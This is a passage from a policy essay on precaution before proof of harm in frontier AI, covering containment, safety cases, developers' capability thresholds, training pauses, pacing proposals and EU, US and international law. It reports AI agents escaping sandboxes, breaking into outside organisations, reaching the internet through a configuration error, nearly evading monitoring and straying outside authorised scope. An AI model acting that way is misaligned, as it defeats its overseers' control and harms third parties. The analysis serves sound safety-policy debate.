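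*Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms* notes that the Asilomar participants expected their risk estimates to be intuitive at first and to improve as knowledge grew. Containment would be strictest at the start and adjusted as the estimates improved. Guttinger describes this as a two-step strategy in which containment first created a safe space, and researchers then used that space to find out how dangerous the organisms were. Their findings could then show that containment was no longer needed.

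The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the country's biological research, turned the scheme into detailed guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of physical containment. Britain wrote its own guidelines, and *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts that Europe's molecular biology organisation compared the two sets and left each country free to choose. As research continued without the feared disasters, the NIH relaxed its guidelines in stages from the late 1970s, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed few special precautions.

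Many scientists regard this as a success, and it did let research continue while people learned, but two doubts remain. Guttinger thinks the containment worked but isn't sure that the experiments inside it could settle whether modified organisms are safe outside the lab, a question some scientists still dispute. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that knowledge in the 1970s may also have been too poor for any risk assessment to mean much. In that case, the assessment was a formality, and the biologists took a dangerous step and were lucky. The absence of a disaster can't settle whether the assessment was meaningful or the biologists were lucky, just as lighting a match without harm at 3 percent methane proves little.

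### How much of Asilomar carries over?

AI developers are in a similar position to the biologists in some ways. Experts disagree about whether the worst outcomes are possible, the feared harm could spread by copying itself, and a few organisations do the most advanced work. AI developers can also assume a hazard without detecting one. A developer could treat every new frontier model as though it could break out of a computer network and would try to. The developer would keep the model on isolated machines protected against theft, let only vetted staff use it, and loosen these limits as evidence came in. A regulator could check such barriers without knowing whether the model was dangerous.

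The barriers themselves are harder to build because AI agents, unlike bacteria, can work out how to get past them. In July 2026, agents got out of an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. There is also no good equivalent of the feeble bacterium. A developer could try to leave knowledge of viruses out of a model's training, but customers pay for general ability, which may be what makes a model dangerous.

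AI developers also have different reasons to cooperate than the Asilomar scientists did. Berg and his colleagues were mostly academics who depended on public grants, so a funding agency could enforce its guidelines by threatening to withhold money. They also acted out of self-interest, fearing that a public debate would bring crippling restrictions. But they could still publish results from a contained experiment, whereas a developer earns almost nothing from a contained AI model. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* (September 2026) cites Asilomar as a precedent and observes that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. Anthropic and OpenAI are competing for dominance ahead of share listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

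The most serious difference may be in what researchers can learn behind the barriers. Guttinger compares Asilomar with the partial ban on editing the DNA of human embryos that scientists called for in 2015. Researchers can safely check whether an editing tool cuts in the right place, because the result shows up in an embryo within days. But testing for a danger like later harm to the person requires release, because the embryo has to become a person and the harm could take a lifetime to appear.

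Testers can find out on isolated machines whether a model is able to break into a network. But how a model behaves among millions of users, or when it has good reason to think its actions have real effects, may become clear only in use. A trial with a few hundred users can reduce this uncertainty, as medical trials do, but it exposes people to the danger it measures. Containment can therefore help most with dangers that depend only on what a model is able to do, and least with those that depend on what it tends to do or on how society responds.

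### Asking the developer for the argument

A regulator without a detection tool can also require the developer to explain why its system is safe enough. In a safety case, the developer states a claim about a particular use, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each of those. For the virus model, the main claim might be that releasing it to 200 vetted researchers won't help anybody make a weapon. The smaller claims might be that the vetting excludes impostors, that nobody can copy the weights, and that the company would notice a suspicious pattern of questions within a day.

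Those smaller claims are that the arrangements would hold even if the model were harmful. Outsiders can test them by hiring people to pose as researchers or to try to steal the weights. A safety case can therefore replace the question of whether the model is harmless, which nobody can answer, with several narrower questions that people can answer. It also puts the burden of proof on the party that knows most about the system.

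The difficulty returns when a case has to rely on how the model will behave. If no available evidence could establish the claim, a regulator with a high standard will reject every case, and the requirement becomes a ban without an end date, which is the outcome Barnett expects. A regulator with a low standard will accept cases that prove little, and the process becomes a formality, as Asilomar may have been. The regulator can reduce this problem by saying in advance what evidence would be enough for each level of access. If nothing would be enough for full public release, it is better to say so, because developers can then concentrate on the narrower uses for which a case is possible.

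Safety cases also rely on the honesty of people who want approval. According to Homeland Security Newswire, Boeing hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus, and people died as a result. Aviation regulators missed the problem despite decades of experience. An AI regulator would have much less experience, so it would need its own specialists, access to the model and the power to refuse approval.

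### Paying for the detector first

The New London school explosion shows that finding a detector can be cheap but is not enough. The US Bureau of Mines studied warning agents for gas between 1919 and 1931. Dunn reports that it also considered chemicals that irritate the eyes or cause sneezing, many of which were too toxic or corrosive. The Bureau judged ethyl mercaptan the best because that chemical was the most effective at making people complain of leaks. It finished this work six years before the explosion, but the work saved nobody in the school because no law required the odorant in the pipes. Funding for AI detection research would similarly need a rule requiring developers to use what the researchers find.

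Research costs much less than a halt, but it protects nobody until it succeeds. If developers keep building more capable models at full speed, the detectors may always be a generation behind. This is why Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for slowing progress "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". Research and a slowdown are more useful together than apart, because researchers can use the extra time to develop detectors before more capable models arrive.

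It is less clear whether researchers can develop detectors for dangerous AI without first building it. The Bureau of Mines didn't need to cause an explosion to test ways of detecting gas, because methane was well understood and a small deliberate leak is chemically the same as a large one. AI researchers can run similar tests on weak models. For instance, they can train a small model to lie about its work under certain conditions and check whether a probe of its activations detects the lie. A method that fails on a small model with a known fault is unlikely to succeed on a large one, so these tests are a safe way to rule out bad methods.

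Success on a small model is less informative. Biologists use mice in the same way, and Guttinger observes that nobody approves a medicine on mouse results alone. The last test is always on people. A capable model might deceive in ways that a small one can't, or detect that somebody is probing it. Researchers also can't plant a kind of fault that nobody has thought of, and the record of ozone and smog suggests that unexpected kinds of harm take the longest to control.

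The remaining option is to develop detectors in steps. Researchers calibrate their tools on one generation of models, whose faults have had time to emerge, and use them on the next, which is only somewhat more capable. Detection then lags only slightly behind the models' dangers, and nobody has to build the most dangerous system first. This approach also limits how fast developers can increase capabilities, because each step has to be small enough for the old tools to work on the new model. Results on AISI's Zero Energy range showed that the steps aren't always small. After a jump of that size, researchers would have to contain the new model as though it were dangerous until they had checked whether their tools still worked on it.

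## When have AI developers held back without proof of harm?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write a few convincing paragraphs on almost any subject, and released only its smallest version. The company feared that people would use the larger versions to mass-produce fake news and spam, although nobody was known to have done so. Holding them back made the model harder for outside researchers to study, and some accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. The company released the larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

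OpenAI had no rule for when to start or stop holding GPT-2 back. Developers have since written such rules for themselves, in the form of capability thresholds. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in 2023, has AI Safety Levels (ASLs) modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. OpenAI has a similar policy, the Preparedness Framework. The table simplifies the thresholds that mattered most in 2025 and 2026.

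| Threshold | What a model at this level could do | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3, for weapons | Significantly help someone with basic technical training to make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon | Strengthen protection against theft and misuse |
| OpenAI's "High", for biology | Help a novice create a known biological threat | Have safeguards in place before release |
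| OpenAI's "High", for hacking | Automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of serious software flaws | Have safeguards in place before release |
| OpenAI's "Critical", for hacking | Break into many well-defended critical systems without human help | Have safeguards in place during development too |

A company that sets a threshold early does not yet know which product the threshold will delay, so it has less reason to set it conveniently high.

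### Three precautionary ratings

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under ASL-3 safeguards without establishing that the model needed them. In one small trial, people using the model wrote plans for obtaining a biological weapon that scored about two and a half times as high as those of people with only the internet. Anthropic considered this result too close to the ASL-3 threshold to dismiss. It added filters to block detailed questions about such weapons and made the model's weights harder to steal. Most customers would rarely have noticed the filters, but they use computing power and sometimes block legitimate biologists. Anthropic said it might relax the safeguards if further testing showed the model was below the threshold. Instead, it applied the same level to the more capable models that followed.

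In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice do severe harm. It released the product with extra monitoring and trained it to refuse dangerous requests. In February 2026 it gave GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers, its first "High" rating for hacking, again as a precaution, and reserved the most sensitive uses for vetted security professionals. Both precautions mainly burdened people with good reasons to ask dangerous-sounding questions. No finding of safety ended either precaution, and stronger models soon made the original doubts irrelevant.

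### How "cannot rule out" shifts the burden of proof

The company gave all three ratings because it could not rule out danger. Suppose a company considers a model dangerous if at least 40 percent of novices who use it can complete a certain laboratory procedure. In a trial, 5 of 20 novices succeed, or 25 percent. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 49 percent.

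The trial doesn't show a rate of 40 percent, but 40 percent is within the plausible range. The company can therefore release the model without extra safeguards if somebody has to prove that it is dangerous, but not if the company has to rule danger out. A larger trial in which 50 of 200 novices succeed would narrow the range to between 19 and 32 percent, and the company could then drop the safeguards. Under the "cannot rule out" rule, a company that finds the safeguards expensive has a reason to pay for the larger trial. Alessandra Arcuri had this incentive in mind when she wrote about who should produce the evidence.

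The shift is only partial, because the company still chooses the threshold, runs the tests and judges the results. It is also easier to accept than a shift that could lead to a ban. A false alarm about Claude Opus 4 meant some unnecessary filters, so even a small chance of danger could justify the precaution. As tests become too easy for new models, companies may be unable to rule out danger for any of them, and the safeguards will become routine for every release.

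### Astra and the "Critical" level

OpenAI applied the same reasoning to its highest level on 7 August 2026, when it determined that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the evidence as preliminary. Because "Critical" requires safeguards during development, the company required its own researchers to use its strictest isolation for work involving Astra, and it monitored every use of the model with tools. Much of the training and testing had to stop until staff moved it to more secure computers, and safety research moved first.

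OpenAI says these measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The monitoring alone used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was "Critical", and two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations. Paying customers were to get a version soon afterwards that refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI's finding confirmed the concern behind its August precaution, but the company ended the precaution because it judged the safeguards good enough, less than four weeks after first raising the possibility that the model was Critical. In practice, reaching the threshold affected how OpenAI handled the model but didn't settle whether anyone should have it.

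### Pauses that followed incidents

OpenAI also stopped some of its training that summer, but mostly in response to the July break-in. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents involved had got into four unnamed services as well as Hugging Face. OpenAI first halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Smaller training runs and tests continued.

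Anthropic also held back that summer after incidents in which its models broke into three outside organisations during hacking tests run without their usual safeguards. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that about 150 product engineers moved to security and related work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job, an unusually concrete condition for ending restraint. Fortune (2026) reports that the transfers began in April, so some happened before Anthropic disclosed the incidents in late July. The company also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. Axios notes that neither company was stopping AI development.

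A pause after an accident can still be a precaution against something worse. The July break-in did little damage, but OpenAI feared what more capable models might do, and it gave the early evidence about Astra as another reason for slowing down. However, a company that waits for an incident before improving its isolation is relying on the first incident being small.

The August measures were also incomplete. On 20 September, about three weeks after the largest run resumed, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI again suspended training and internal use of its most capable models. This 11-day pause ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

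During those days, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them "escape sandboxes, move between systems, and reach the live internet". The company fixed the flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before resuming. It also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors, though one may still exist.

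Outsiders have confirmed only part of OpenAI's account of its training pause. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI did find and fix real weaknesses during the pause, but it alone decided when it had fixed enough of them.

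### A model withheld after internal tests

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example of restraint before harm. The model was due for public release in October 2026, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The company had some evidence that the model's inclinations, rather than its abilities, were dangerous. With Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the question had been whether the model could do something terrible if asked. Filters and customer checks are much less useful against a model that does things nobody asked for, so withholding it altogether makes more sense.

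OpenAI shelved a flagship model while rivals were releasing theirs, though it kept selling the original GPT-6 Astra. By December it had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and seems to have replaced the shelved model rather than cleared it for release. A successor needs its own evidence, since it may no longer have the fault or may only show it less often in tests.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

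Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* explains that Anthropic's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic now publishes plans for its safety work and reports on the risks of its models. It would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards if it had no significant lead over its competitors.

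One executive explained that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". The heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow AI down without regulators. The earlier example of five firms holding matches partly supports them, because one firm's restraint lowered the overall risk only a little. The old condition may also have been impossible to meet, since today's tests can't show for certain that a powerful model is safe.

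Critics reply that plans and reports inform people about danger but don't stop a company from training its next model. Also, if every company adopts the new condition, none has to pause when several are close together, because none has a significant lead. Yet companies are most tempted to cut corners when the race is close.

Both sides can cite Anthropic's later conduct. It held back training in the summer of 2026 even though the old promise did not bind it, which suggests that a company can be cautious without one. But it also chose what to stop and for how long, and a promise with fixed conditions would have let outsiders object if it had done too little.

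### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In September 2026, seven months after Anthropic dropped the promise, its chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons. One is that AI has been improving much faster since about the summer because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He argues that, if nobody limits it, this process could advance too fast for people to understand and control the results.

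The other reason is the July break-in. Amodei accepts that it hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but thinks that more capable agents with the same tendencies could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents could take over the entire internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a judgement rather than a calculation, but the forecast about capability can be tested because the period he names runs from March to September 2027.

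Amodei says a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first proposed a pause, because researchers could have done little with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models do show the relevant behaviour, so he expects an extra year or two of research on them to reduce the risk greatly. This option-value argument depends on how quickly researchers can turn such observations into working safeguards.

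His plan has three steps:

1. Developers give outside evaluators permanent access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, partly because competition law may forbid such agreements.
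3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, and explains why the more ambitious levels would be hard to enforce. The 1963 treaty on nuclear tests left out underground explosions because other countries couldn't reliably detect them from a distance. The arms agreements that Amodei takes as a model limited missiles, which satellites can count, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

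The same commentary draws on a mathematical model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which two players race for a technology that might destroy them both. In one of its four outcomes, the leader pauses and the player behind sprints to catch up. According to the commentary, Amodei expects this from China and wants to prevent it by restricting chip exports. In the model, however, the player behind stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. If that is right, giving China evidence about accidents might achieve more than export controls, though a two-player model leaves out much of what governments consider.

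### Agreement, dissent and suspicion

Amodei's rivals mostly agreed with him in public. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to give evaluators the same access and saw no need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. Elon Musk, whose company also builds AI models, wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also favoured a slower pace. Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported the evaluators but warned against letting a handful of companies control AI.

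Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, arguing that companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe, according to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns without demanding that rivals do the same. Meta's delay is a case of voluntary restraint, but it shows only that the incentives worked once. A company bears the full cost of its own delay, while most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on other people. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, also objected, but he called for an immediate, indefinite international moratorium.

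Many critics suspected that Amodei's proposal served his company. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had already accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to win favourable rules. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, considered that charge and concluded that the company's leaders sincerely believed what they said. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Even if its leaders were sincere, these interests could have made the proposal easier for them to believe in.

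Economists judge a promise partly by what the person making it gives up, and Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) applies that test to the three steps. Admitting evaluators is expensive and exposes a company's secrets, so that commitment is credible. The agreements among companies and governments would also bind Anthropic's competitors, and in any other industry people would call that a cartel. Il Foglio suggests narrower remedies, such as certified isolation for tests, fast reporting of incidents and full liability for negligent releases. These would address accidents like the July break-in but do little about AI that speeds up its own development.

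The evaluators may be less independent than they sound. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, have influence only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator without that backing can report a problem but can't make the company fix it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, which would give Accenture a strong reason not to upset its client. Still, the October report on OpenAI's weaknesses is evidence that outside reviewers sometimes publish unwelcome findings.

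### A delay with no incident behind it

Anthropic went further in November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but announces steps that Anthropic has taken alone. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company postponed the start of its next model's main training run from November to January, by at least six weeks, to protect the weights better and improve the model's behaviour. Small-scale research continued. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and related work, and more than 100 others were to follow.

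Anthropic's delay is closer to pure precaution than the summer pauses were. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account on a partisan website, reports Amodei as saying that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. It also reports that Anthropic had put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it got better at detecting misuse. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Its rival Google kept releasing models during this period, including four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

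Investors didn't punish Anthropic for the delay. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’*, cites a report that the company's shares, which had begun trading only weeks before, rose about 9 percent that day, so the delay may have cost less than Amodei implied. But he had also written that Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own, and investors may have been reacting to that instead. Mynavi News reports that shares in several software companies fell in response to his statement.

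Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait after it finishes training any model that advances the frontier. During that time, staff may use the model for safety and security research but not to make the next generation more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, along with compulsory risk assessments, outside audits, embedded evaluators and safety standards that rise with a model's abilities.

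The length of the wait before each new model matters a great deal if AI starts to speed up its own development. Suppose the first new model takes 90 days to build and each later model takes half as long as the one before. Without a wait, developers could build any number of models in under 180 days, which is impossible in practice but shows how fast the process could run. They could finish 13 models in a year if they had to wait 14 days before starting each one, but only 3 if they had to wait 60 days. The real effect of waiting would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working during the wait.

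Sceptics doubt that the proposals or the promises are firm enough. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, written shortly before the second essay, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, so opponents attack things that supporters don't want and supporters claim benefits that wouldn't appear. The waiting period partly answers this complaint by specifying an activity and a number of days. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz writes that companies have let evaluators in but not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also questions Amodei's assurance that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely, because Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find that out.

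The November delay raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Anthropic says it will postpone training again if its safety and security work isn't good enough by January, but its own managers will judge that work.

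## What do laws and pause proposals require before harm appears?

Companies that set their own limits also decide when they have met them. A law can give that decision to someone else, but most laws on frontier models don't. The European Union can take a model off its market before it has harmed anyone, while California and New York mainly require developers to publish their safety plans and report safety incidents.

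| Law | Trigger | What the developer must show | What could stop a release | What would end the restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | A general-purpose model with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 training operations | That it has assessed and reduced the risks | A Commission request to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Commitments that the Commission accepts |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | A ban on releases with an unreasonable risk of such harm | Safeguards that made the risk reasonable |
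| California's SB 53, in force | More than 10^26 operations, with most duties only for developers earning over $500 million a year | That it has published a safety framework and follows it | Nothing in the law | No restraint to end |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Close to California's | Close to California's | Nothing in the final version | No restraint to end |

### Europe's power to block a model

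The AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", meaning that their most powerful abilities could cause harm across the EU market. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses this risk. Twenty thousand chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would exceed that threshold in about two weeks and reach California's threshold of 10^26 in nearly five months. Because computing power is only a proxy for a model's abilities, the Commission can also designate a model below the EU threshold.

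Crossing the threshold shifts part of the burden of proof to the developer, since nobody has to show first that the model is dangerous. The developer must notify the Commission and, if it thinks its model is an exception, show why. Otherwise it must test the model, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to comply. Developers who sign it decide in advance how much risk they will accept and promise to go ahead with a model only if it stays within that limit. The code covers loss of control as well as weapons and hacking. But the companies choose the limit themselves, so it has the same weakness as their own capability thresholds.

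The Commission's enforcement powers set the European law apart. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but that the Commission could not fine their developers until 2 August 2026. According to *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93* of the European Commission's online guide to the Act, officials can ask for documents, then evaluate the model themselves or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. They can then request safeguards, or ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

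These requests are effectively mandatory because the European Commission can fine a developer that ignores one. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and that the Commission can evaluate models before release.

The Commission can demand safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern". That is much less than proof of harm, but more than the "cannot rule out" standard that OpenAI applied to Astra. It also puts the burden on officials, because a developer can release a model without permission and keep selling it if the evaluation is inconclusive. Inconclusive evaluations may be common, given how little today's tests can establish.

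The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the case without finding that the model is safe. Developers can realistically meet this condition, but its value depends on whether anyone later checks that they kept the commitments.

Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when these powers began. Since AISI took months to build a single hacking test, a unit of that size can examine few models in depth. The work has started with formal requests for information, the first of which Mätzler dates to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their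 safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

Meanwhile, an EU amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed another part of the Act, the rules for "high-risk" uses such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027 or August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards were late. Legislators chose fixed dates, which companies can plan around more easily than a condition, but the rules will start whether or not the standards are ready.

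Even the Commission's strongest powers only restrict access to the European market. A developer could keep training a withdrawn model and using it elsewhere, and a ban on sales would not have prevented the July break-in.

### What American states require

California nearly enacted a law, SB 1047, that could have stopped the release of an AI model. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, quote an official analysis that describes the bill's targets as models so advanced that they were "not yet known to exist". Before training a model, a developer would have needed a way to shut it down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack, and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable.

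The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, said California's SB 1047 would force developers to engage in "speculative fiction". Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, mainly because it used size and cost to decide which models to regulate. He argued that this would burden large models doing harmless work and give the public false confidence about small ones. That is a fair criticism of a threshold that could lead to a ban.

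SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, is milder. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, and a report whenever it releases a new frontier model. It must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use of its models, which rules about sales don't cover. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

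California can't use SB 53 to block a model, however alarming the report is. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking the law, including for failing to follow its own framework, which gives company promises some legal force. But a developer may change its framework, including by dropping a promise to pause as Anthropic did in February 2026, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

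The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the act close to California's law. The act now mostly requires disclosure, including reporting an incident within 72 hours.

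Both laws consist of what Casper and colleagues call process rules, so officials who learn of an urgent danger from a report need some other law to act on it.

### Do governments already have a duty to act?

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already requires states to regulate the risk that AI could cause human extinction. Their argument has four steps.

1. Scientists disagree about whether the threat exists at all, and precaution is meant for threats of that kind.
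2. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and it reaches beyond the environment.
3. It requires states to act, rather than merely allowing them to.
4. States have a duty to protect life, so they must take precautions against dangerous AI even when private companies build it.

The second step is the most disputed. Customary international law binds states generally, not only those that join a treaty, because states follow a practice and accept it as law. Precaution appears in treaties on the climate, the ozone layer, the seas and biodiversity, and according to a leading textbook, there is enough support for "a strong argument" that it has become custom. But in 2006 a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel observed that no international court had authoritatively decided that it had.

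In July 2025, a few months after Druzin and colleagues first made their case, the International Court of Justice addressed precaution in an advisory opinion on climate change. The court listed the customary duties that apply, including preventing significant harm to the environment and cooperating to protect it, but put precaution in a separate list of "guiding principles" for interpreting other rules. This counts against treating precaution as a binding duty in its own right.

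The court still gave precaution considerable weight within the duty to prevent harm. That duty requires "due diligence", a serious effort with the means a state has. A state that ignores "plausible indications of potential risks" fails that standard, even if no harm has happened yet. The more probable and serious the possible harm, the more a state must do, which resembles the reasoning behind the break-even formula. States must also consider activities together when each seems insignificant alone. If this requirement applied to AI, a government could not defend a long series of releases by showing that each one added very little risk.

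This duty, however, concerns the environment. Druzin and colleagues note that states have also accepted precaution in agreements on chemicals and food safety, and that an EU court has extended it to health and consumer protection. These are good precedents for treating precaution as a general idea, but the EU court was applying EU law, and food-safety rules have little bearing on software. Arie Trouwborst, a legal scholar they cite, concludes that the principle is still restricted to the environment in general international law. The WTO's appeal body said in 1998 that, outside environmental law, the principle "still awaits authoritative formulation".

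Precaution therefore needs to attach to some other binding duty if it is to apply to AI. One possibility is a 1949 ruling, recalled in the climate opinion, that no state may knowingly let its territory be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. That rule isn't limited to the environment, and it might cover a country whose data centres host agents that attack hospitals abroad. But "knowingly" is a poor fit for precaution, which deals with cases where nobody knows whether the harm will happen.

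Druzin and colleagues rely on the right to life, a more promising basis. Human rights law doesn't directly bind AI companies, but it requires states to protect people from threats that others create. The European Court of Human Rights has applied this duty to a waste site and a reservoir near people's homes, and to natural disasters, so the threat need not come from a human attacker. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main global treaty on civil and political rights, says states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" even if nobody dies.

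The case law doesn't yet fully support the argument. The committee's explicit endorsement of precaution concerns environmental damage. Druzin and colleagues also cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, in which the committee considered whether islanders' lives were at risk from sea levels 10 to 15 years ahead. This shows the committee will examine a distant threat, but it found no breach of the right to life, partly because those years gave Australia time to act. A government accused of neglecting the risk from AI could offer the same defence, which would fail only if the evidence showed that time was running out.

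Enforcement is weaker still. China has never ratified the civil and political rights treaty, and the United States hasn't accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the committee. The right to life binds both countries anyway because it is also customary law, but there is no obvious court to hear a complaint against either of these two leading AI powers.

Even if Druzin and colleagues' argument succeeded completely, it would not produce a pause. They leave the form of regulation for later work, and the rulings they use call for states to set up rules on matters such as licensing and supervision but give them considerable freedom in how to do so. A government with a disclosure law could claim to have done enough. Druzin and colleagues want developers to carry the burden of proof, since developers have most of the information, but they concede that this reading lacks sufficient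 international support. The International Court of Justice rejected it in 2010 in a dispute over pulp mills on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, holding that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden.

The argument is strongest when limited to a duty to assess the danger. A government that did not try to assess the danger from its own AI industry would struggle to claim it had taken reasonable care. Requiring an assessment is itself a precaution, and the assessment can show whether stronger ones are needed.

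States that choose to act can also use precaution as a legal defence, which is less controversial. Suppose a country bans a foreign AI model and the developer's government complains of unfair trade. WTO rulings have allowed governments protecting health to rely in good faith on the views of a respected minority of scientists. The country would still have to follow the ordinary trade rules, but it wouldn't have to wait for most experts to agree. That would help a government apply its rules to imported models as well as domestic ones.

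The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, adopted a framework convention on AI in May 2024. The treaty requires each party to consider a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that the party itself judges incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It does not specifically address extinction.

### What the public appeals ask for

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. The institute wanted developers to use the time to write shared safety rules, checked by outside experts, that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". It also wanted governments to impose the pause if companies would not stop on their own.

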